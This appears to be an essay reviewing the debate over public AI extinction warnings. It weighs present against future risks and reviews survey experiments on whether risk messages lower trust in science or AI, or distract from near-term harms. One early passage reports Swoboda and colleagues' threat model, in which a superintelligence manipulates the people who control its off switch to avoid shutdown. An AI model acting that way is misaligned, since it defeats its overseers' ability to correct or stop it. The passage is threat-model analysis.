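Price shows that the risk of extinction deserves attention, but not that public alarm is the best way to get it. Boisjoly warned people who had the power to stop the launch, and they failed to act. Emergency room doctors routinely act on faint suspicions without frightening the people in the waiting room. Governments could similarly act on AI risks without alarming the public by inspecting laboratories, funding research or requiring companies to report accidents in confidence.

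He would probably answer that AI had no equivalent of NASA's review process. He thought that until it did, responsibility fell on anyone able to influence the debate, including scientific journals. That is a reason to speak publicly, but it weakens as governments hire people who can act on a private warning, and strengthens again if those people ignore the warnings, as NASA did.

False alarms also do more harm in public than in private. An unnecessary investigation wastes some researchers' time, but an unnecessary panic can delay useful products, as Thierer complains, and makes the next warning harder to believe. It is therefore consistent to investigate a possible danger on weak evidence but require much stronger evidence before banning something.

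Public warnings, unlike private ones, tell voters about decisions they could take part in. Swoboda and colleagues examine the view that humanity will pass several checkpoints on the way to a dangerous superintelligence and can stop at any of them. They doubt the late checkpoints, such as switching the machine off, because a superintelligence could manipulate the people in charge of the switch. The early checkpoints, above all the decision whether to build it, look more dependable, and the 2023 pause letter was an attempt to use one. If the useful decisions come early, people have to hear about the danger before there are many visible signs of it.

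### The false choice between present and future risks

Price argues against choosing between present and future risks, because good regulation has to deal with both. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh made this case before ChatGPT existed, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They think researchers who worry about the distant future should care about today's policies, research directions and collaborations, because early decisions limit later choices. They add that researchers who work on privacy or bias could use the forecasts and contingency plans of those who study long-term risks.

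Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that lawmakers find it easier to amend an existing law than to write a new one. A government that starts screening AI models before release because of present harms can therefore later screen for worse ones. Some tests serve both purposes. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A team looking for abusive output also learns how easily users can manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it contains. Making companies liable for accidents, such as those involving driverless cars, would encourage more careful testing in general. The three law professors also want a truce among advocates of regulation because legislators are unlikely to act while those advocates disagree about why AI is dangerous.

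Henrik Sætra and John Danaher, whom Price cites for a similar view, want both camps to use the standard methods of company risk management. A company places its risks on a grid by likelihood and impact. Bias would rank high on likelihood and extinction high on impact. The company then decides whether to tolerate each risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. The pause letter was a call for the last option. Sætra and Danaher also want people to judge the size of a risk separately from the political effects of talking about it. Much of the quarrel described so far is about those political effects, and they concede that critics who think extinction talk serves the powerful are unlikely to fill in a grid.

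### Catastrophe by accumulation

These proposals list present and future risks separately. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that present risks can build up into existential ones. Geoffrey Hinton drew a similar separation when he told CNN in 2023 that his concerns were different from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks this assumes only one route to catastrophe, which she calls decisive, in which a superintelligence causes an abrupt, enormous event that kills everyone or permanently cripples civilisation. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, in which individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total.

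| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems that each do local damage |
| Spread | Through nearly every part of society at once | Through particular sectors, which then destabilise one another |
| Catastrophe | Abrupt, with nothing to hold it back | Gradual weakening, then collapse after a further shock |
| Suitable oversight | Central control, as with nuclear weapons | Many sector regulators that share data |

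Her main illustration is a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made reasonable public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and both democracies and dictatorships watch their citizens constantly. None of this threatens human survival. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. People who no longer believe the news cannot agree on what happened, governments busy with their own crises fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The trigger resembles the swarm attack that Amodei feared.

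Lost trust helps cause the catastrophe in this scenario, because a society that believes nobody cannot organise its own rescue. If extinction warnings did destroy trust in governments and the press, as critics say, they would slightly increase the risk they describe. Deceptive reassurance would also increase it once people found out.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly disruption spread during COVID-19. But the pandemic is evidence only that crises spread fast. Most economies recovered from it, so she still needs to argue that a global crisis could become permanent. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She considers this complexity a strength because it is realistic, and calls for better monitoring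 and computer simulations. Until those exist, a regulator cannot know how close society is to the threshold. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route is less plausible than the decisive one, but gives no probability for either.

A broad framing that left out extinction would omit part of the problem, because fixing present harms might not prevent it. Swoboda and colleagues consider the argument that AI becomes dangerous only through human failings such as carelessness and malice, and that nobody needs to spend much on studying AI takeovers because there are already good reasons to correct those failings. They reply that studying takeovers may be necessary to learn which failings matter most, and that humanity might get only one chance to get this right.

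### Objections to a broad framing

Preventing bias and preventing loss of control often require different regulatory tools. A limit on the largest AI models, for example, would do nothing about a landlord's biased screening software. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill on catastrophic risk partly because he thought its focus on the largest models overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might do as much harm. The online forum Just Security adds that different organisations are best placed to handle different AI risks. Kasirzadeh accepts much of this. She recommends central control for one kind of existential risk and decentralised monitoring for the other, but would combine them in a single system. Tokson and colleagues also accept that many uses of AI need their own rules. The overlap they describe is largest in testing and liability and much smaller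 in anti-discrimination law.

Money and attention are also limited. Price thinks a united community would waste less of both on narrow specialisation, but he does not say how it should divide them. His own principle makes the division harder, because even a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction works out at eight million expected deaths, which no case of biased hiring can match. If a joint programme ranked risks by multiplying likelihood by impact, preventing extinction would take nearly the whole budget, and Gebru and Bender would have good reason to stay out of it. People who favour a broad framing therefore need some other principle, such as a guaranteed share for people AI is already harming.

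A more serious difficulty is honesty. Tokson and colleagues suggest that fear of catastrophe can win support for comprehensive regulation from people who do not normally worry about discrimination or privacy. Campaigners against extinction could do the reverse, talking about child safety because it is popular while mainly wanting limits on advanced AI. Even if all the facts in such a campaign were true, supporters who discovered its purpose could reasonably feel used, and the next campaign would suffer. Opponents could also ridicule the least plausible item on a combined list, which might discredit the rest. Experiments with combined messages can test whether this happens.

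A coalition can avoid the deception if its members are open about their different reasons. *Bridging the gap* proposes that the two camps use what lawyers call an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a policy but not on why it is right. A group worried about faulty benefit decisions and a group worried about rogue superintelligence could both ask for independent inspections of AI models, each giving its own reason in public, though they would still have to decide what the inspectors look for first.

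## Whether risk messages lower trust in technology

Thierer and Andreessen think extinction warnings lower trust in technology generally, while Gebru and her co-authors think they make people too willing to believe chatbots. Several researchers have shown people messages about AI's risks and then measured their trust, which fell in some experiments and held steady in others. But the messages dealt mainly with near-term harms, such as wrong medical advice and lost jobs, so the results are weak evidence about extinction warnings. One older experiment used a sentence about the end of humanity, but the researchers asked people whether they supported AI, and a person can support a technology without trusting it.

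### Faith in science after a negative article

The experiment that comes closest to testing the critics' claim about technology as a whole was part of a May 2024 survey of American adults. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) describes the experiment's control group, the 1,330 respondents who read only a short definition of AI before giving their opinions. Another 829 people read a 426-word mock news article on the benefits of AI, and 877 read a 405-word article on its risks. Both articles covered the same subjects, including health care, jobs, public safety and education. On education, for example, the positive article said AI would tailor lessons to each pupil, while the negative one said students might no longer learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers.

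Everyone then answered the same questions on seven-point scales. To measure trust in science, the three researchers asked whether science enables people to overcome almost any problem or "creates unintended consequences and replaces older problems with new ones". Readers of the negative article scored 0.22 points lower on trust in science than the control group. They agreed 0.31 points more strongly that scientists should understand all the possible problems before releasing more AI applications, a statement the researchers used to measure belief in the precautionary principle. They also rated federal regulation of AI 0.21 points higher in importance. The positive article did not measurably change any of these three answers.

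An average fall of 0.22 could mean that 22 in every 100 readers moved one step down the scale, or that 11 moved two steps, while the rest did not move. The fall is 3.7% of the scale's range, compared with rises of about 5% in support for precaution and 3.5% in support for regulation. These changes are small, but they followed a single article that takes about two minutes to read, and the trust question was about science as a whole, not AI.

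Opinions of AI itself changed much more. Participants rated the likely effect of future AI on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. The negative article lowered the average rating by 0.80 points, more than three times the fall in faith in science, and the positive one raised it by 0.40.

The loss of faith in science would probably reduce support for AI only slightly further. Palm and colleagues found that people in the control group who scored one point higher on faith in science were about 0.22 points more supportive of developing AI, after controlling for sex, education, party and experience with chatbots. If that link were causal, a 0.22-point fall in faith in science would reduce support for AI by 0.22 × 0.22, or about 0.05 points.

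In the published text of the experiment, the negative article's effect on support for developing AI is −0.67 and the positive article's is 0.24. The same two figures appear for a different question, whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. This could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems likelier, so the −0.67 needs checking against the full tables before anyone relies on it for either question. The figures for faith in science, precaution and regulation do not have this problem.

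Thierer could reasonably cite the rise in support for precaution as evidence for his fear that frightened people will demand proof of safety before they allow anything new. But people can agree that scientists should understand problems in advance without wanting a licensing system or a ban. Good news can also change opinions on regulation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which a positive message about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation, which the positive news article had not done.

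### Why the result does not settle the dispute

The negative article was mainly about near-term harms: serious errors, unfeeling robots, surveillance and worse schooling. The study therefore cannot show that a fall in faith in science after reading it was caused by talk of extinction. If anything, the result is a problem for critics such as Hanna and Bender, who want the public to hear more about present harms, because that is roughly what these participants read about. The researchers also combined several risks in one article to make it resemble real news, and they accept that they cannot tell which risks had the effect.

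The trust question is also ambiguous. Antibiotics cured deadly infections and also led to resistant bacteria, so a well-informed person could agree with both ends of the scale. Someone who moves a step towards "new problems" after reading about AI's errors may trust scientists as much as before but have a new example in mind. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, an analysis of American survey data from 2023 to 2025, gives some reason to suspect this. Respondents thought worse of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believed AI science was causing unintended consequences. The question about faith in science also contains the phrase "unintended consequences", so some readers may have answered it with AI in mind.

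The researchers also didn't ask whether scientists are honest or competent, the qualities O'Neill thinks people should judge before trusting anyone. A slightly lower score might be more accurate, since science creates new problems. Critics would have to show that the control group's faith in science was about right before calling the drop a harm.

The groups also differed in how they were screened. The survey firm removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which would mean reading the negative one at more than 800 words a minute. The control group had no article, so the firm removed nobody from it on those grounds. If the three groups started out equal in size, the two reading groups lost between 34% and 38% of their members to exclusions. Those who remained were probably more patient than the average member of the control group, and patient people may have started with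 a different level of faith in science.

Readers of the positive article had passed the same 30-second test, and their faith in science did not measurably differ from the control group's. Removing people who failed the test therefore probably does not by itself explain the lower faith in science among readers of the negative article, unless good news about AI raised faith enough to hide the effect of the removals. Comparing the two groups of readers directly would be fairer than comparing either with the control group.

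The researchers had made firm predictions about support for AI and for regulation, but they treated trust in science and precaution as open questions. An unpredicted result is more likely to be a fluke than a predicted one, although chance alone would rarely produce one this strong. The finding needs to be replicated, preferably with more than one question about trust and a second round of questions some weeks later.

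### One sentence about the end of humanity

An earlier experiment, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), did mention human extinction. It surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. One group read a sentence saying that, according to some people, AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". A second group read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. A third read both sentences, and a fourth read neither. Participants then said whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI.

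The frightening sentence had little effect. People who read it averaged 2.41, against 2.50 for people who read neither sentence, a difference small enough to be chance. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.21 to a rise of 0.03. The sentence could therefore have lowered the average by up to about 5% of the scale's range, but a larger fall is unlikely. People who read the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59, significantly higher than those who read the frightening one.

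Bingaman and colleagues also showed some participants pictures. Images of killer machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films had no clear effect by themselves. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw those images with the frightening sentence, and highest (2.70) among people who saw pictures of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants with the hopeful sentence. A warning may therefore reduce support more when a newspaper prints it under a picture of a red-eyed robot, and the scientist who gave the warning usually doesn't choose the picture.

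This is still weak evidence about extinction warnings. The sentence mentioned both the end of humanity and disrupted lives, so any effect could have come from either. It was also very short and unattributed, whereas the 2023 statement was signed by Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies. And someone who distrusts AI may support funding research on it to make it safer.

Bingaman and colleagues suggest that one reason for the small effect is that human extinction is such a broad risk. Research on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, indicated that people react more to specific risks to individuals than to broad ones. If the same applies to AI, a story about a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice could lower trust more than a forecast of extinction does.

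Hearing the extinction case at length can change people's minds about the danger. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. But the audience had chosen to attend, Soares co-wrote the book, and the survey covered risk and priorities, not trust.

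### Trust in particular AI systems

A person might become more careful with chatbots without thinking any worse of technology, which is closer to what Gebru and her co-authors want. Researchers in Germany and the United States have tested whether messages about AI's faults have that effect.

Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, ran two experiments in Germany in August 2025. In the first, 862 people read a news article about a study in which medical professionals compared a chatbot's and doctors' answers to patients' questions and preferred the chatbot's 79% of the time. One paragraph of the article emphasized either risk or progress. The risk version warned that the chatbot could invent facts, that it often protected health data poorly and that nobody knew who would be liable for its mistakes. The progress version promised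 faster and more personal information. Some participants also read a paragraph that described the chatbot as warm and understanding, or as precise and free of bias.

Participants then rated statements about AI systems that provide scientific information, for example that such systems are reliable. When the article had no extra description of the chatbot, readers of the risk paragraph trusted such systems less than readers of the progress paragraph, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. The gap shrank to about 0.03 points with the warm description and reversed slightly with the precise one. Across the three versions, it averaged roughly 0.14 points. The effect cannot have been very robust, since a single reassuring paragraph was enough to cancel it.

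Silva Luna and colleagues' second experiment used an article about ChatGPT and labour shortages. In the risk version, experts warned of foreign political manipulation, false information and the gradual replacement of teachers and office workers. The 868 participants then chatted with an AI system about an unrelated subject, brain-computer interfaces, before rating their trust in AI. Those who had read about progress trusted AI only 0.11 points more than those who had read about risks, a difference that could easily be chance. The risk article also had a weak indirect effect, lowering trust by only about 0.05 points by raising fear. Using a helpful chatbot may have influenced trust more than the article did.

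Neither German experiment had a neutral group, so the 0.43 could be due to the risk paragraph lowering trust, the progress paragraph raising it, or both. Many participants also answered carelessly, which usually makes real effects look smaller. Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions, but that would have removed about three-quarters of the sample, so they relaxed the rule before analysing the data.

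A more thorough warning had a larger effect. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, divided 500 American adults into five groups. One saw only the standard notice that AI can make mistakes. The others worked through a series of cards, each describing a risk of chatbots with an example from a conversation about health. On a five-point scale, trust in chatbots on health matters averaged 2.73 among people who saw the cards and 3.13 among those who saw only the notice, a difference of 10% of the scale's range. Cards about risks specific to health lowered trust more than cards about general risks.

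Zhou and colleagues regard this fall as a correction. People who knew less about chatbots had trusted them more, and the cards lowered their trust most, which narrowed the gap between them and better-informed users. But in O'Neill's terms, well-placed trust also requires knowing when to rely on something, and the cards did not make people more confident about that. Trust also fell unevenly across uses. People became less inclined to prefer chatbots over web searches for medical questions and for help in living with a disability. They still preferred chatbots for emotional companionship, although Zhou and colleagues note that AI systems have been linked to suicides.

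Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a warning can help people resist persuasion by a chatbot without making them generally suspicious of AI. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed housing policy or another political topic with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a four-sentence warning that developers or others can prompt chatbots to persuade people and that chatbots' answers may be one-sided. The warning cut the change in opinion by about half. Average trust in generative AI fell by 0.83 points on a 0-to-100 scale, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69.

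On the same 100-point scale, the negative news article's effect on faith in science would be a fall of 3.7 points, and the health cards' effect a fall of 10. The short warning therefore probably damaged trust less than either, if at all. The comparison is loose because the three studies measured trust in different things, but it is evidence against the idea that every warning about AI makes people generally distrustful.

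| Message | Does it mention extinction? | What people rated | Difference as a share of the scale's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative news article, US, 2024 | Mainly near-term harms | Faith in science | 3.7% lower |
| One sentence on AI's dangers, US, 2020 | Yes | Support for AI | 2.3% lower, possibly chance |
| Risk paragraph instead of progress paragraph, Germany, 2025 | No | Trust in AI that gives scientific information | 7.2% lower, or almost none if the article also praised the chatbot |
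| Health risk cards, US, 2026 | No | Trust in chatbots for health | 10% lower |
| Short warning about persuasion, US, 2026 | No | Trust in generative AI | 0.8% lower, possibly chance |

Trust fell most when people read a detailed message about a particular use of a technology and were then asked about that same use. It fell less, or not detectably, when researchers asked about something broader. This pattern suggests that people are fairly selective, and that a warning about one danger does not automatically lower trust in technology in general. An extinction warning might be an exception, because it concerns AI as a whole and gives a chatbot's user nothing in particular to watch for. The warning about persuasion, by contrast, described one-sided answers, which users could look out for.

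### Evidence from earlier technologies

People argued about warnings and trust long before ChatGPT, particularly over nuclear power. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to lose than to gain. He asked 103 university students to imagine a large nuclear power station near their homes and rate how much each of 45 news events would change their trust in its managers. Bad news had far more impact than good news. For instance, a year without reported safety problems did little to raise trust, while news that officials had covered up a problem lowered it severely.

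Slovic gave several reasons why trust is easier to lose than to gain. Bad events are usually specific and visible, such as an accident or a lie, while good management produces long periods in which nothing happens. People also find sources of bad news more believable than sources of good news. Once they distrust someone, they avoid the contact that might change their minds and interpret new events with suspicion.

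The American news articles produced a similar pattern. The negative article changed opinions of AI twice as much as the positive one, and only the negative article affected faith in science. But nobody can ensure that two articles are equally forceful, so part of the difference may come from how the articles were written.

Slovic's students were reacting to what managers did, not to a scientist's forecast, so his results apply more directly to the Hugging Face attack than to the 2023 statement on extinction. They also suggest that a company would risk far more trust by hiding such an attack than by admitting it. The only good news that substantially affected the students was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists would monitor the plant and have the legal power to close it. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators access to AI companies is similar but weaker, since access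 does not include the power to shut anything down.

Later work on gene technology qualified the asymmetry. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. They too found that bad news mattered more on average, but people with firm opinions tended to interpret events in line with what they already believed. If people treat AI news the same way, an extinction warning would have less effect on people firmly for or against AI than on the undecided. An average such as 0.22 could then combine a larger fall among the undecided with almost none among everyone else.

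Precautions can also alarm people. In *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, Peter Wiedemann and Holger Schütz (2005) used experiments to study how people react to precautionary measures against the electromagnetic fields of mobile phone networks. Telling participants about the precautions tended to raise their concern, make the risk seem greater and lower their trust in the protection of public health. Participants apparently reasoned that the authorities would not take precautions against something harmless.

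If people react to AI in the same way, inspecting AI models or delaying a training run may frighten the public even if nobody mentions extinction. Fear and precaution could then reinforce each other, since the American news article about AI's risks increased the demand for precaution. This supports part of Thierer's argument, but it is a poor reason to avoid precautions. Unlike the alarm about mobile phones, which did harm without any benefit if the phones are harmless, some alarm about advanced AI is accurate if the technology is dangerous, and the precautions may prevent a disaster that would damage trust far more.

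Genetic engineering is an example of a technology whose own scientists raised the alarm. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, in case they created dangerous microbes. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the next year and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, temporarily halted some of the experiments anyway. It let them go ahead with extra safeguards after a panel of local residents recommended doing so. National rules became looser as researchers gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

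Thierer could cite the halt in Cambridge as an example of alarm leading to restrictions, and defenders of open warnings could reply that neither lasted. The episode does not show what the public would have thought of gene technology without the letter. It also differs from the AI debate, because Berg and his colleagues named particular experiments, stopped them and could test many of their fears in a laboratory. Most signatories of the 2023 statement kept working on AI, and nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

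### The experiment that is still missing

To find out whether extinction warnings lower trust, researchers would need to compare them directly with other messages. They would randomly assign people to read an article about extinction, one about near-term harms, one that combined the two, or a neutral one. Hoes and Gilardi have compared headlines on existential and immediate risks, but they studied concern about those risks, not trust in technology. All the articles should be of similar length, including the neutral one, which could describe how engineers build data centres. The researchers could then apply the same rule about skimming to everyone, which would avoid the weakness of the 2024 experiment.

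The combined article is the hardest to write. If it is as long as the others, each danger gets half the space, and if it is twice as long, readers get twice as much bad news. A fifth group that read a double-length article about near-term harms would help separate the effect of combining the subjects from the effect of reading more bad news. Separate volunteers should also rate the articles beforehand for how frightening and believable they are. Otherwise, a vivid article about extinction might lower trust more than a dull one about bias because of its vividness rather than its subject. Existing concern also varies by subject. In Palm and colleagues' control group, average concern on a seven-point scale was 5.34 about faked election material and 4.42 about robots becoming conscious.

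Surveys need separate questions about trust in AI companies, AI products, scientists, government and technology generally. Bullock and colleagues have already written some. For AI companies, they asked how far people trust them, whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and whether an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions. For AI technology, they asked about trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and AI that plays games. Researchers should report the question about control separately, because extinction warnings explicitly include the claim that companies may lose control. A reader who then rates companies lower on control has understood the warning but may still think the companies are honest.

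A study of trust in technology generally would have to ask about things other than AI, such as new medicines, power stations and aircraft. Half the participants should answer these questions before any about AI. If trust in medicines fell only among those who answered the AI questions first, question order would be a more likely cause than the risk message.

Who gives a warning might matter as much as what it says. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an April 2026 experiment that varied whether AI's risks were visible and who supplied the information: an AI, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or popular science commentators. The 635 Chinese participants rated their trust in AI and in science before and after, so the data show how individuals changed as well as how groups differed. But each of the 12 combinations had only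 about 53 people, too few to detect a small effect reliably. For extinction warnings, it would be most useful to compare a chief executive and an independent scientist giving the same message, since critics suspect executives of using such warnings as advertising.

The experiment would have to be large. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people needed in each group is roughly 16 times the squared standard deviation divided by the squared effect. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, detecting a fall of 0.22 takes about 750 people per group. But the dispute is about whether extinction warnings do more damage than other bad news, and that difference may be only half as large. Halving the effect quadruples the number, to about 3,000 per group, or 12,000 for the four basic articles. Hoes and Gilardi recruited nearly that many, so a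 sample of this size is feasible. Varying the speaker as well would require even more people.

Participants should also use a chatbot, since O'Neill considers conduct better evidence than poll answers. They could ask it factual questions, some of which it would answer wrongly, and decide which answers to accept. Readers of the extinction article will accept more wrong answers if Gebru and her co-authors are right, and reject more right ones if Thierer is right. If they rejected the wrong answers and accepted the right ones, the warning would have improved their judgement, even if their average trust fell. Repeating the questions a month later would show whether any of these effects lasted.

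## Whether extinction warnings draw concern away from near-term harms

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether people who read that AI might destroy humanity worry less about biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Mostly they did not, although one of the three studies found some evidence that they did. There is much less evidence on whether extinction warnings distract newspapers, funders and legislatures, which may find it harder than individuals to attend to both kinds of risk. No experiment has yet shown how the warnings affect trust in technology.

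### The headlines and the questions

Hoes and Gilardi ran their first study in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, their second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and their third in June with 4,800 Americans. They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and let each person join only one study. Separate groups read about extinction, immediate risks or benefits. To keep the writing similar across these groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and their opening text in the style of the *New York Times*.

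In the first study, participants rated how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, a measure Hoes and Gilardi call capability. They later realised that it might mix up how probable a problem is with how bad it would be. Someone who thinks a rogue AI is very unlikely but would be devastating could reasonably give a high or a low answer. In the second study they therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years (likelihood) and how significant its effects would be if it happened (impact). In the third they asked about all three measures to see whether people answered them differently.

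In the third study, participants rated existential risks well below immediate ones for both capability and likelihood, even if they had just read about extinction. But they rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about the same, which is odd, since human extinction would have a far greater impact than widespread job losses. Some participants may have given high scores to anything that sounded serious, so the impact ratings need careful interpretation.

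### How extinction headlines changed the ratings

The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. Each P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Change | P value | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
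| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
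| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines raised belief in AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 6% to 7% of the five-point scale's range, so readers clearly did not ignore them. If they had, the lack of an effect on other worries would mean little.

If thoughts of extinction drew concern away from present harms, people should have rated AI as less capable of causing those harms, or the harms as less likely. In the first study the capability rating rose instead, and in the third neither rating clearly changed. A rough calculation from the third study's published figures suggests that a fall of more than 0.2 points on either ten-point scale is unlikely.

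### The fall in perceived impact

The exception is the perceived impact of immediate risks. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated it 0.42 points lower than the control group did, or nearly 5% of the scale's range. This is close to what critics fear. A reader who has just read about extinction may still expect employers to use biased hiring software, but consider it less serious by comparison.

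The credibility of this result depends partly on how many hypotheses the researchers tested. They tested 69, with 18 in the first study, 27 in the second and 24 in the third. If no headline had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁹, or about 97%.

Researchers therefore adjust P values upwards when they run many tests. The simplest method multiplies each P value by the number of tests, so 0.04 among 24 tests becomes 0.96. This method produces few false positives but misses many real effects. Hoes and Gilardi used a milder correction, which raised one P value in the third study from 0.04 to 0.25.

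The correction left the 0.42-point fall with an adjusted P value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold. This alone is a poor reason to dismiss the result, because 0.051 and 0.049 are practically the same strength of evidence. A better reason is that when Hoes and Gilardi asked more people the same question in the third study, they found a rise of 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.40. The second study's other notable result, a rise of 0.36 in the perceived likelihood of immediate risks, also largely disappeared.

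But the third study did not repeat the second exactly. Half the participants in the second were British, and all in the third were American. In the second, each person rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate risks, while in the third everyone rated all of them. The fall could therefore be real among British people, or among people who consider one harm by itself. Another British study could test both possibilities.

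Hoes and Gilardi claim in their article's title that existential risk narratives "do not distract" from immediate harms. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones, a wording that fits the evidence better.

### From individual worry to public attention

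Five headlines are a brief exposure, and by February 2024 even the control group had lived through most of a year of public argument about extinction. If that argument had already made people care less about bias, it would have affected every group equally, so comparing the groups would not show the effect.

Participants could also give every risk a high rating, whereas editors have limited front-page space and senators have limited time for questions, so they must choose which risks to focus on. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank outcomes, but they used the separate ratings to test the distraction hypothesis. They studied only the public. A 2023 essay in the magazine Noema warned that fear of a rogue superintelligence could also distract regulators and AI researchers.

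Research on climate change suggests that a new threat can draw attention away from an old one without reducing worry about it. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have limited emotional resources, so a new threat makes them worry less about an old one. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tested this against the arrival of COVID-19 in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*. As attention to the pandemic rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found only limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

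A British study similarly found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, based on surveys of 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020. The researchers also examined about 124 million British tweets and found that people were tweeting less about the climate, as The Psychologist reports. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* also linked the pandemic to changes in climate discussion on Twitter, but interpreted them as support for the finite pool of worry. The disagreement is partly about whether tweets measure worry. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* notes that surveys tend to favour the attention version.

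The comparison with AI is imperfect, because COVID-19 was killing people and closing schools, while extinction by AI is a forecast. But it shows why Hoes and Gilardi's results cannot show what happens in institutions. The public could stay just as worried about biased software while journalists and politicians spend their time on something else.

### News coverage

Extinction takes up a small share of the news about AI's dangers. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language articles that mentioned negative effects of AI. The articles came from 27 countries and appeared between January 2022 and October 2024. About 7% mentioned existential risks, while 51% mentioned societal risks, such as job losses and election deception, and 33% mentioned legal and rights issues, such as privacy and discrimination.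 Of the six categories, only environmental damage received less coverage, at about 2%.

The percentages depend on how researchers define the categories. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers examined news coverage in six countries and grouped extinction with more ordinary failures, such as chatbots with weak safeguards. This combined category appeared in 20% of the American articles, well behind socioeconomic and environmental harms (37%) and malicious use (31%). Within it, right-leaning American outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote more about unreliable products. Readers of some outlets may therefore see much more about extinction than the average suggests.

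Allaham and colleagues could not retrieve most of the articles they identified, often because of paywalls. In the 27-country study, the language model put about 15% of a test sample into clearly wrong categories. These errors are too small to turn 7% into a majority. A more serious problem is that the distraction hypothesis is about change over time, but both studies pool nearly three years of news.

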